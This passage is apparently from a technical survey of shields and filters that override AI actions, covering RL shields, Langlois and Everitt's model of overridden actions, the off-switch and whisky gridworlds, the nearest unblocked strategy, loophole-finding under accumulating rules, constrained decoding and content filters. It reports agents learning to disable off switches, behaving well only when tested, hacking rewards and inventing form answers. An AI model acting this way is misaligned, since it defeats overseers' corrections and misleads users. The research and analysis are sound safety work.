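Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds of shield interfere as little as possible, meaning that they forbid an action only if, according to the model, it could lead to a violation that no later action by the agent would prevent. The proof covers when a shield intervenes, but not how much it changes the agent's action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) likewise counts an interference whenever a shield placed after the agent overwrites an action, regardless of the replacement.

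Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the promise fails if the rule allows a small chance of harm. Suppose an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, and each room offers an action that always ends in failure. The rule allows failure at most half the time. An agent that would take the action in only one of the rooms obeys the rule, but an agent that would take it in both always fails. The shield observes only the room the agent enters, so whatever it allows there, it will either block some agents that obey the rule or let through some that break it.

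### Who chooses the replacement

"Nearest" has an obvious meaning for a robot's velocity but often has none for a list of separate actions. If a shield forbids an office assistant to delete a file, the list doesn't determine whether the closest alternative is moving the file, emailing its owner or waiting. The water-tank agent has only two actions, so a shield that blocks opening the valve can only replace it with closing the valve.

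In the basic design of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield's builders choose the replacement for an unsafe action. It can be any safe action, which their definition calls "arbitrary but fixed". They also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the permitted action with the highest estimated value. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) does the same for discrete actions and suggests projection for continuous ones.

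Heck and colleagues use a shield for agents that choose actions at random. Suppose an agent would go north with probability 0.6, east with 0.3 and south with 0.1, and north is unsafe. The shield removes north and scales up the other probabilities in proportion, so east gets 0.75 and south 0.25. This is a projection because no other permitted distribution is closer to the original in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. But this rescaling works only if the agent gave some probability to a safe action. If the agent was certain to go north, the shield picks among the safe actions at random.

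The choice of replacement may affect what the agent learns. In an experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot on a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two regions without hitting walls or a moving opponent. It found the best path when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones, but settled on a worse path when it proposed only one action or was penalized. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement, because ranking more actions also let the robot update more of its value estimates at each step.

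### A model of overridden actions

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability for each possible next state s′. A discount factor γ < 1 makes later rewards count less. The model does not include overrides, because the agent always executes the action its policy selects.

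Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one function:

Pₐ(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides, it equals the probability that the policy gives to a. With a shield, it is zero for every forbidden action. The function can depend on the agent's whole policy, not only on the action it currently proposes, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt call the result a Modified-Action Markov Decision Process. The model also covers damage, since a broken motor changes which action the agent executes.

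Many learning algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from executing a in s. In Q-learning, these estimates settle where

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over every next action a′. The function Pₐ does not appear. The left side is the value of the executed action, whether the agent or the supervisor chose it. The right side uses the value of the best next action, even if a supervisor would stop the agent from taking it. The equation is therefore the same as it would be without overrides, so Q-learning reaches the same policy.

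Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action, and Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

In virtual Sarsa, a′ is the action the policy proposes in s′. As training goes on, the policy increasingly proposes the action with the highest estimated value, so the equation becomes the Q-learning equation and the agent again ignores overrides. In empirical Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent executes in s′, drawn from Pₐ, so future overrides lower the value of the states where they happen. But the agent still picks its current action as if that action could not be overridden.

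The fourth approach tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most:

choose π to maximise E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], with every action drawn from Pₐ

Evolution strategies repeatedly vary a policy and select the variants with the highest total reward. Since that total includes the effect of every override, the best policy is adapted to all of them.

### One robot, four learning rules

An invented example shows how the four rules differ. A delivery robot can take job A, which earns a reward of 6, or job B, which earns 10 if it drives fast and 8 if it drives slowly. A supervisor stops nine out of ten attempts to drive fast, and a stopped robot earns nothing. For simplicity, later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

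| Learning rule | Job chosen | Speed it would propose in job B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | B | Fast | 1 |
| Virtual Sarsa | B | Fast | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | A | Fast | 6 |
| Direct reward maximisation | B | Slow | 8 |

Q-learning values driving fast at 10, the reward the robot earns each time it actually does so. It attributes the results of the supervisor's interventions to stopping. Empirical Sarsa also values driving fast at 10, but it values job B, where the supervisor is strict, at only 1, so it avoids that job. Only direct reward maximisation learns to drive slowly, which avoids the override.

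Langlois and Everitt describe two ways an agent can escape correction: it can move to states where overrides are rarer, for instance by hiding or disabling a switch, or it can shape its policy to avoid triggering an override now. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa give the agent no incentive to do either. Empirical Sarsa gives it the first incentive, and direct reward maximisation gives it both. In this example the designers want the second incentive, because it makes the robot slow down. It is less desirable if the override depends on a test that the agent can game. In another experiment, with simulated oversight, the agent trained with the evolution strategy learned to behave well when tested and to exploit a flawed reward when acting for real.

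The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa require agents to keep experiencing every action in every state, so they don't cover a shield that always blocks some actions. An agent behind such a shield never learns what reward those actions would have brought. The equations for empirical Sarsa sometimes have no solution. The proofs also apply to agents that store a separate value for each state and action, not to neural networks. In a separate test, REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, behaved unlike any of the four, and Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation to later work. This limits what the theorems imply for language models, which developers often train with policy-gradient methods.

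### The off switch and the whisky

The main experiments use two small grids from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of test environments for reinforcement learning. In the Off-Switch environment, the agent walks to a goal through a cell where a supervisor permanently stops it half the time. It can first make a detour to a button that disables the off switch. In the standard version, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and earns a reward of 42 if nobody interrupts the agent, while the detour takes 12 steps and earns 38. If the agent takes interruptions into account, the detour earns more on average, because a stopped agent never reaches the goal.

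In Whisky-Gold, a bottle stands on the shortest path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but after that 90% of the agent's actions are random. In the standard version, walking around the bottle earns 44, while the route through it typically earns about 1. Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid to make learning easier. Because random wandering does less harm on a small grid, they also made the random steps more likely to lead away from the goal.

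| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved as the designers wanted in both environments. Q-learning's estimates leave out both future interruptions and the stumbling that follows the whisky, so it leaves the off switch alone but treats the whisky as reward with no drawback. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy include both effects, so they avoid the whisky but disable the switch.

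Whether an agent learns to prevent or seek interruptions depends on whether the effect of the override enters the quantity that its algorithm optimises. Earlier, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that Q-learning and a modified Sarsa learn to do neither. *AI Safety Gridworlds* associated the difference between Q-learning and ordinary Sarsa with off-policy learning, in which an agent can learn about one policy while following another. Q-learning is off-policy and ordinary Sarsa is not. But virtual Sarsa learns on-policy and still ignores the switch, so this distinction does not predict the behaviour.

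### Marking a command as a command

In both grids, something replaces the agent's chosen action with another. The data don't show whether a supervisor's decision or an injury caused the replacement, so the same learning rule treats both cases alike unless its designers specify which is which.

Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers control whether an agent adapts to changes in its actions by choosing which action to record. For a supervisor's override, they record the executed action, and Q-learning ignores the override. For the whisky, they record the action the agent proposed. The agent then learns that after a drink, a proposal to step right usually leads somewhere else, and it learns to avoid the bottle. This works only if the replacement action depends only on the current state and what the policy proposes there, so it would not work for a supervisor who examines the rest of the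 policy.

If the designers made the same change for the delivery robot and credited rewards to proposals, driving fast would be worth 1 and driving slowly 8, so Q-learning would choose job B and drive slowly. In Off-Switch, however, crediting proposals would give Q-learning an incentive to press the button.

This complicates the advice to treat the filter as part of the environment. Oh and colleagues used that approach to prove that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance, because their agent learns to account for corrections. If the filter is fixed and the agent can't tamper with it, the agent can avoid corrections only by proposing permitted actions, which is what the designers want. If the agent can reach the off switch, it can also avoid corrections by disabling the switch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the value estimate on the executed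 action. With Q-learning, an agent trained this way leaves the switch alone, but it also overlooks damage.

Designers must also know in advance which events are commands. If a delivery robot's wheels stop, a supervisor may have pressed a button or a motor may have burnt out. If a burnt-out motor were recorded as a command, the robot would not learn from it to look after its motors.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the same grids to four language models from 2025, without telling them the goal or the rules. On the off-switch task, a reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 41.3 on the hidden safety measure, close to the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption cell for an object to collect. It walked in, and when the supervisor stopped it, it concluded that it had picked the object up. GPT-5-mini scored −17.8.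 The models weren't trained on this grid, so these scores don't test whether overrides during training would teach a model to resist them.

The high scores on Whisky-Gold are also hard to interpret. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9, more than the 44 available by walking around the whisky, so it probably drank the whisky in many runs and still reached the goal. In the original software, the whisky raises a learning agent's exploration rate. A language model has no such setting, so drinking the whisky may not have hurt its performance.

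### The nearest unblocked strategy

Agents that account for a prohibition may find a way round it that has the same fault as the forbidden action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, makes this argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference website Arbital. If programmers forbid the option a system ranks highest, the next-best option is often a very similar one that just escapes the ban.

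Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. It starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, and after they ban the known drugs, it sets out to invent a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it considers paying humans to do it, and then an advertising campaign. Each ban seems to work until the AI can consider more options.

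The argument depends on three conditions. The system must search for whatever scores well on its goal, so that a substitute scores well for the same reason as the original. The range of options must be too large for people to list every close substitute. And the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, banning the centre square leaves no near-copy of it, as anyone can confirm by checking all nine squares. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define a win exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of bans.

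A projecting filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposal. In Yudkowsky's argument, the system instead picks the permitted action that scores highest on its own goal, without measuring distance. That action resembles the forbidden one because similar actions tend to have similar results. By its own measure, the system loses only as much as the ban on its first choice makes unavoidable. The projection in the trading example frustrated the proposer's intent, but the nearest unblocked strategy serves it and frustrates the designers' intent instead.

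To avoid the distortion that projection causes, some shields choose the permitted action with the highest estimated value. This repairs a distorted plan if the estimates are right, but if they are wrong, it finds the nearest unblocked strategy. How designers impose a ban also matters, because overriding a Q-learning agent's actions doesn't teach it to avoid the override, whereas a penalty is part of the reward, so even a Q-learning agent will look for ways around it.

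Yudkowsky concludes that an AI should work within a set of approved strategies, rather than being free to do anything its programmers forgot to forbid. A shield that offers a list of safe actions doesn't meet this standard, because it makes the list by removing whatever its specification rules out, and any unsafe action the specification misses stays on the list.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied on the same page that a system built to maximise something while avoiding a list of bad methods looks "totally doomed". He argued that reasonable developers would therefore try other designs, such as systems that don't pursue an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky expected that many of those designs would contain a similar search once specified in detail. Both thought bans were weak, and they disagreed mainly about how often developers would rely on them.

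### What happens when rules accumulate

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to Yudkowsky's story. They trained a language model to write strategies that score well under simulated regulations, such as the rules for airline tickets or drug patents. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it, and later strategies that broke the rule earned nothing. They made 32 of the environments by taking real regulations and removing amendments that had closed known loopholes.

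The trained model found strategies matching 61% of those amendments. A model that received the growing list of rules but no training found strategies matching 43%. In five environments, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores came early, but new loopholes kept appearing. Later strategies often kept the same mechanism and changed only enough to fit the wording of the new rules. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

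Many of the later strategies scored poorly, so the bans may still have made exploitation less profitable. A second language model simulated the institutions and judged the matches, although it agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Liu and colleagues also did not measure how similar each strategy was to the previous one. Their results support the claim that the search continues around a ban, but not the claim that it settles on the closest remaining option.

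Penalties worked better in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task). The experiment subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever it detected a hack during training, and the model's real performance recovered and kept improving. For one 7-billion-parameter model, larger penalties also reduced hacking on programming tests outside the training environment, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another.

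The difference may lie in what each ban covered. Liu and colleagues wrote each new rule against a particular strategy, so variants of that strategy were still allowed. The penalty in *Countdown-Code* applied to any hacking the detector could recognise. This is closer to noughts and crosses, where a ban can cover every option with the same fault, but it requires a reliable test for that fault.

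## A language model forced into a required format

When a language model has to produce a calendar entry or a database query for other software to read, the program that runs it can block every continuation that would break the required format. The finished text is then sure to follow the format, but its content can still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a request for a 30-minute meeting with someone called Leo. The model produced a valid entry with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but set the length to 180 minutes.

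Here the proposed action is the model's probability distribution over what to write next, and the executed action is the corrected distribution. The safe set contains every unfinished text that can still be completed validly. The intent is the designers'. They want a correct answer, or an honest statement that there is none, in a form that software can read.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program that runs the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It either picks at random according to these probabilities or always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding).

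Constrained decoding adds a check before the model picks each token. Engineers describe the required format with a formal grammar, a set of rules that determines which texts are valid. Many grammars describe a form of JSON, a notation in which named fields hold values, such as {"answer": "14"}. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) explains how a checker uses the grammar to find every token that would make a valid text impossible. The program masks these tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities proportionally so that they add up to one.

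### The smallest change to each token

Masking and rescaling is the same projection that Heck and colleagues use for agents that choose actions at random. Its measure of distance is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions q and p, this is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

The sum is over all outcomes x, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when q and p are identical, and large when q often produces outcomes that are rare under p.

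*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a short proof. Let p be the model's distribution over the next token, let α be the total probability it gives to permitted tokens, and let q be the rescaled distribution, so that q(x) = p(x)/α for each permitted token. Then any distribution r that uses only permitted tokens satisfies

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + log(1/α)

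The last term is the same for every r, and KL(r‖q) is zero only if r equals q. Rescaling is therefore the smallest possible change, and its size is log(1/α). The change is about 0.11 if the model assigns 90% of its probability to permitted tokens, and about 4.61 if it assigns them 1%.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) shows that the divergence between the masked model and the original over whole texts is the sum of log(1/α) over all steps, averaged over the texts the masked model generates.

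### How small changes lead to an unlikely text

In an invented example, a model's first token is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The required format allows only one ending after each. The model follows A with its allowed ending 1% of the time, and B with its allowed ending 90% of the time.

Both first tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask doesn't change the first step. The program picks A 90% of the time, then forces the valid ending. But if the model wrote 1,000 texts freely, about 9 would be valid texts starting with A and 90 would be valid texts starting with B. Exact conditioning, which means keeping only the valid texts, therefore gives A only about 9% of the time.

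| | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that start with A | 90% | 9% |
| Texts that start with B | 10% | 91% |
| Divergence from the original model | 4.16 | 2.31 |

The divergence for masking comes entirely from the second token, which contributes 4.61 after A and 0.11 after B, for an average of 4.16 when weighted 90 to 10. Exact conditioning is the projection of the model's distribution over whole texts. The proof above applies to it, with α as the probability of writing any valid text, which is 0.099. The divergence is therefore log(1/0.099), or 2.31, and no method that always produces valid texts can have a lower one. The remaining 1.84 of masking's divergence comes from minimising the change one token at a time, as control filters do from instant to instant.

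*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how forcing a model's output to fit a grammar can reverse the text's meaning. In its example, the model gives most of its probability to "great" and "huge", but the grammar permits neither. Greedy decoding picks the most likely permitted word, "real", and produces "real disaster", although the grammar also permitted "major success".

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that masking and exact conditioning differ in general. Their counterexample has two valid texts, "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40%, and then completes a valid text 10% of the time after "a" and 1% of the time after "b". Masking starts with "b" 40% of the time, whereas exact conditioning does so about 6% of the time.

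They also find exactly when masking and exact conditioning agree. Let h(v) be the probability that the unmasked model will end up with a valid text if it writes token v next. By Bayes' rule, exact conditioning gives each permitted token a probability proportional to p(v)h(v), while masking gives it one proportional to p(v). The two therefore agree at a given step only if h is the same for every permitted token. In the first example, h is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B.

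The gap can be large in real models. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured it for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts, which runs from 0 to 1. The distance was between 0.17 and 0.68 for small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts. For strings of balanced brackets it reached 0.996, so the two distributions hardly overlapped. The bracket case is extreme because the unmasked model had only about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string.

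### Correcting for what comes later

Sampling from the exact distribution requires h for every permitted token at every step. Nie and colleagues prove that calculating h is #P-hard for general grammars, which puts it among counting problems with no known fast solution. When a format has few valid texts, a program can calculate h exactly, and this closed the gap on their JSON formats. A one-token lookahead estimate takes little compute, but it reduced the gap on a bracket task by only 14% and widened it on some JSON formats.

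Park, Wang and colleagues proposed an approximate method, grammar-aligned decoding, in 2024. Their algorithm, ASAp, records the dead ends it reaches and makes later samples less likely to approach them. It gets closer to exact conditioning as it draws more samples, but each new request needs its own samples.

SHIM, a correction from August 2026, does most of this computation in a single training session. For each grammar, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, let the model write 1,000 texts without a mask and recorded which were valid. They then trained a small statistical model to estimate h from the candidate token and the checker's record of the text's position in the grammar. SHIM multiplies each permitted token's probability by this estimate before rescaling.

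They tested it on 14 grammars for short formulas about binary numbers. The table shows the average results across these grammars for the simpler of their two full versions of SHIM.

| Method | Divergence from exact conditioning | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| SHIM | 0.04 | 2.52 |

SHIM came closer than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also slightly faster, probably because it avoided long endings that masking had forced. ASAp would do better with more samples, but Özgü and colleagues found longer runs too slow. With a full grammar for SQL, a database query language, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one text, while SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds. SHIM did better than masking on three of four SQL tasks and worse on the one that joined tables.

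SHIM has to learn from valid texts that the unmasked model writes. In the balanced brackets example, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce none. Staying close to the model's own preferences also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If A is correct in the first example, exact conditioning gives it far less often than masking does.

GrammarRL, from September 2026, aims for better answers rather than exact conditioning. Tuccio and colleagues train the model with the mask in place, much as an agent can learn to propose permitted actions behind a filter. The model writes several valid candidates for each input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them without the mask. The score depends on how likely the candidate is given the input and how well the copy can reconstruct the input from the candidate. Training makes high-scoring candidates more likely and doesn't require a set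 of correct answers to learn from.

The researchers tested GrammarRL on three tasks: translating English into a written notation for sign language, classifying scientific abstracts and finding names in text. Across models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, it raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over greedy masked decoding, with individual gains from 1.0 to 22.8. The trained model writes each text in a single pass, while beam search, which keeps several unfinished texts and chooses the most likely, takes about three times as much generation. But beam search did better at finding names, scoring 0.857 against GrammarRL's 0.787 with the largest model. GrammarRL also needs retraining whenever the grammar changes.

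### What formats do to accuracy

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument that masking cannot make answers worse. The argument holds the question and the reasoning fixed and assumes that the correct answer is valid. Masking divides the probability of each token in that answer by α, which is never more than 1, so the probability of the whole answer cannot fall.

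The first example obeys this theorem. If B is correct, masking raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.10. Exact conditioning would raise it to 0.91, so masking can help a correct answer but much less than exact conditioning would. The theorem counts every badly formatted answer as wrong, even if a person could read it. It also holds the reasoning fixed, so it does not cover a mask that interferes with the reasoning.

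In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on open models, masking generally matched or beat free generation when the prompt matched the expected format. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from masks that encoded a known fact about the answer, such as that it has exactly four letters. Models often did worse when reasoning inside JSON than when reasoning freely, but the researchers attribute this to the prompt, not the mask.

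*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by measuring the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open models, three reasoning tasks and four formats, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format with a mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it before any masking. Most formatted answers were shorter than free-form ones, and a correct free-form answer was most likely to have a wrong formatted counterpart when the two differed greatly in length.

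Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when asked to use the format. GPT-5.4 nano gained 7 to 14 points on logic puzzles, apparently because the template made it work through the clues more reliably. But when a mask forced the same model to answer maths problems in XML, another notation with named fields, its accuracy fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a plan to solve the problem by algebra. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training prepared it only for JSON.

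*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing JSON output with a mask did more damage than requesting it. Asking three models for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Adding the mask then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the effect varies this much between models of similar size, an average is a poor guide to any one of them, and the only safe course is to test the intended model with the mask on and off.

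The calendar task in Ray's study produced an even larger drop. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 200 entries with the format requested but not enforced, and 200 with a mask enforcing it. All 400 were valid, but the share with correct contents fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. Almost all the errors with the mask were wrong durations.

Masking itself is unlikely to explain this result. A mask that permits every valid entry can change only texts that would otherwise have become invalid, and the unmasked model wrote no invalid texts in 200 attempts. The enforced version must therefore have differed in some other way, for instance by forbidding a field order or spacing that the validity check accepted. This is still a hazard, because engineers may not notice that a mask is stricter than their format. Ray also tested three small models on simple reasoning problems, and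 one, SmolLM2, became more accurate with the mask.

Masks help most when they contain information the model lacks. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) build the mask from the database being queried, so the model can name only columns that exist. The share of SQL queries that returned the right result rose from 76% to 100%. Generation was 11% to 18% slower than with a standard mask.

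### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

A format with a single answer field leaves a model no room to work through the problem. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only the answer in JSON. It returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When the model first wrote a draft without the format and then filled in the JSON with the draft in view, it returned 14, the correct value of x.

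They explain the improvement through α. After a draft that contains the answer, the model gives much more probability to the braces, quotation marks and field names that the format requires, so the mask has less to change. Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting raised the average share of answers that were both valid and correct from 32.9% to 43.5%. A model with 1 billion parameters went from 15.2% to 39.0% on school maths problems. But the draft also lets the model reason before it answers, which would help even if masking distorted nothing, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

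Lee and colleagues found that reasoning first helps with or without a mask. When a model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second pass, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. Reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before giving a formatted answer helped in 43 and hurt in 11. The second pass is therefore safer, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens. The second pass also recovered much of the quality that models lost when they had to write essays and other prose in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, whereas the scratchpad did not.

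### Forms with no place for "I don't know"

Letting the model reason first cannot help if the format has no way to express its conclusion. Suppose a form requires a customer's mood to be "positive", "negative" or "mixed", but nobody recorded what the customer said. Any valid answer would then be made up. Even exact conditioning would only choose among made-up answers, so the fault lies in the set of valid texts rather than in the projection.

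*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on questions with no answer. In one set, the model saw a social media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and had to describe how people had reacted. The table lists how often selected models invented a reaction when they answered in prose, in a JSON form that offered "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, and in a form with required fields and no such option.

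| Model | Prose | Form with a way to decline | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. In prose, it almost always admitted that it had no replies to work from, and it always declined when the form had an option to do so. Without that option, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials. No mask was active in these trials, so the model could have broken the format but didn't. The open models are weaker evidence that forms cause invented reactions, because they mostly invented them in prose too.

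Haiku scored 0% because it refused to fill in the form. It wrote an explanation in prose every time, which is honest but would make a program that expects JSON fail. A mask makes a prose answer impossible. Usman ran five of the open models with a mask, and they invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials when the form had no option to decline.

Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the type of field. In a second set of tests, GPT-5.5 had to fill in a form about a support call that had no transcript. In all 20 trials, it invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented the required quotation, because that field accepted any text and the model could write that no quotation was available. When the transcript was present, the four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so their refusals elsewhere were not due to general caution.

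Telling a model not to guess is a poor substitute for changing the form. When models answered in prose, an instruction not to infer people's feelings reduced invention from 39% to 4%, but when they had to fill in required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models tested. Usman recommends adding a value such as "insufficient evidence" to every required list of choices.

Designers need to test separately whether a model uses that value. In about 200 trials where the five masked open models had a permitted way to decline, they never used it for the mood, themes or quotation. Two of them sometimes used it for a field about how controversial the post was, after inventing everything else. Given the untranscribed call, Claude Opus 4.8 ignored the required fields and returned its own small JSON object with a status of insufficient data and a reason. A program could read such a refusal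 if its designers had planned for it, but a mask built from the original form would have blocked it.

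## A language model's words or internal state moved to the safe side

Some filters correct the content of a text, whereas a format mask controls its form. These filters either edit a sentence that a person or a model has written or change a model's internal state while it writes.

When a filter edits text, the proposed action is the original sentence and the executed action is the edited one. The safe set is all text that a rule or classifier accepts, and the intent is what the writer meant.

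The simplest filter deletes every word on a list of insults. Given "That is not a stupid question", it removes "stupid" and leaves "That is not a question". The writer was reassuring someone and now seems to dismiss them. "That is a reasonable question" would have kept the meaning, but it drops "not" and replaces "stupid", so a filter that minimises the number of changed words would still just delete "stupid". The projection in the trading example went wrong in the same way.

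### Scoring whether the meaning survived

Researchers who build automatic editors need a way to catch such errors. RARR, introduced in 2022, searches the web for evidence about a model's statements and edits those that the evidence contradicts. To score how well an edit preserves the original, Gao and colleagues multiplied two numbers. The first is 1 if a human judge finds the original intent fully preserved, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 minus the share of characters changed. Deleting "stupid" and a space changes 7 of 29 characters, so the second number is 0.76, which makes the edit look fairly faithful. But a judge would score the intent as 0, so the product would also be 0.

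*Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), part of the PAN series of text analysis competitions, asked teams to rewrite rude texts in neutral words while keeping as much of the content as possible. The automatic evaluation scores each rewrite from 0 to 1 on non-toxicity, content preservation and fluency, then multiplies the three scores. A rewrite with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 gets 0.58, so a team's average of 0.6 doesn't mean that four in ten of its rewrites failed.

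The system in *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (2024) came first in the automatic evaluation, with an average score of 0.52 across nine languages, and second in the human evaluation, with 0.74. It produced several candidate rewrites of each sentence and then filtered them. A system that does this can choose a better rewrite over the one closest to the original.

Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) ran the next edition, which added six languages. One entry, *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), used a list of toxic words to guide its rewriting and came ninth with a score of 0.612. It removed toxicity more thoroughly than earlier versions of the same system, but its rewrites were less similar in meaning to the original texts. According to *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the 2025 results were still far from the human baseline,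 especially in languages with little training data, and Tatar scored lowest.

The competition also leaves out the hardest cases. According to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), it covers only explicit toxicity, meaning obscene or offensive words in a text that still has neutral content. Such a text can be made polite while keeping much the same meaning. In a threat, the threat is the content, so any acceptable rewrite loses the writer's meaning. The constraint causes this loss, however well the system chooses among the permitted rewrites.

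A classifier can also be wrong about which texts are toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that methods for steering language models away from toxic text made them worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text that was in African American English or mentioned minority groups. They traced this to training data in which harmless uses of such language were often labelled toxic. Later that year, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss for texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. They also found that after strong detoxification, people often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still rated as highly toxic. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* adds that even a person may miss toxic content without knowing a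 community's norms.

### A boundary inside the model

A filter can also act before the model writes any text. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer of the network updates the list. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. It has 1,536 numbers in Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and 4,096 in Ministral-8B, which has about 8 billion. The last layers turn the hidden state into probabilities for the next token, so changing the state can change what the model writes.

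In this kind of filter, the proposed action is the hidden state the model computes, and the executed action is the state that replaces it. The safe set contains every state on the safe side of a learned boundary. The intent belongs to the designers, who want the model to refuse harmful requests and answer all others as well as it did without the filter.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, built such a filter and called it SaP, for Safety Polytope. They collected replies labelled as safe or unsafe and recorded the hidden state of every token at the model's 20th layer. From these they trained a small network that converts a state h into a list of features f(h), together with a set of limits on the features:

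φₖᵀf(h) ≤ ξₖ for every k

Each limit is a flat boundary, and together the limits enclose a region called a polytope. Before the model picks a token, SaP looks for the nearest state that satisfies them all:

minimise ‖h − p‖₁ over h, subject to the limits

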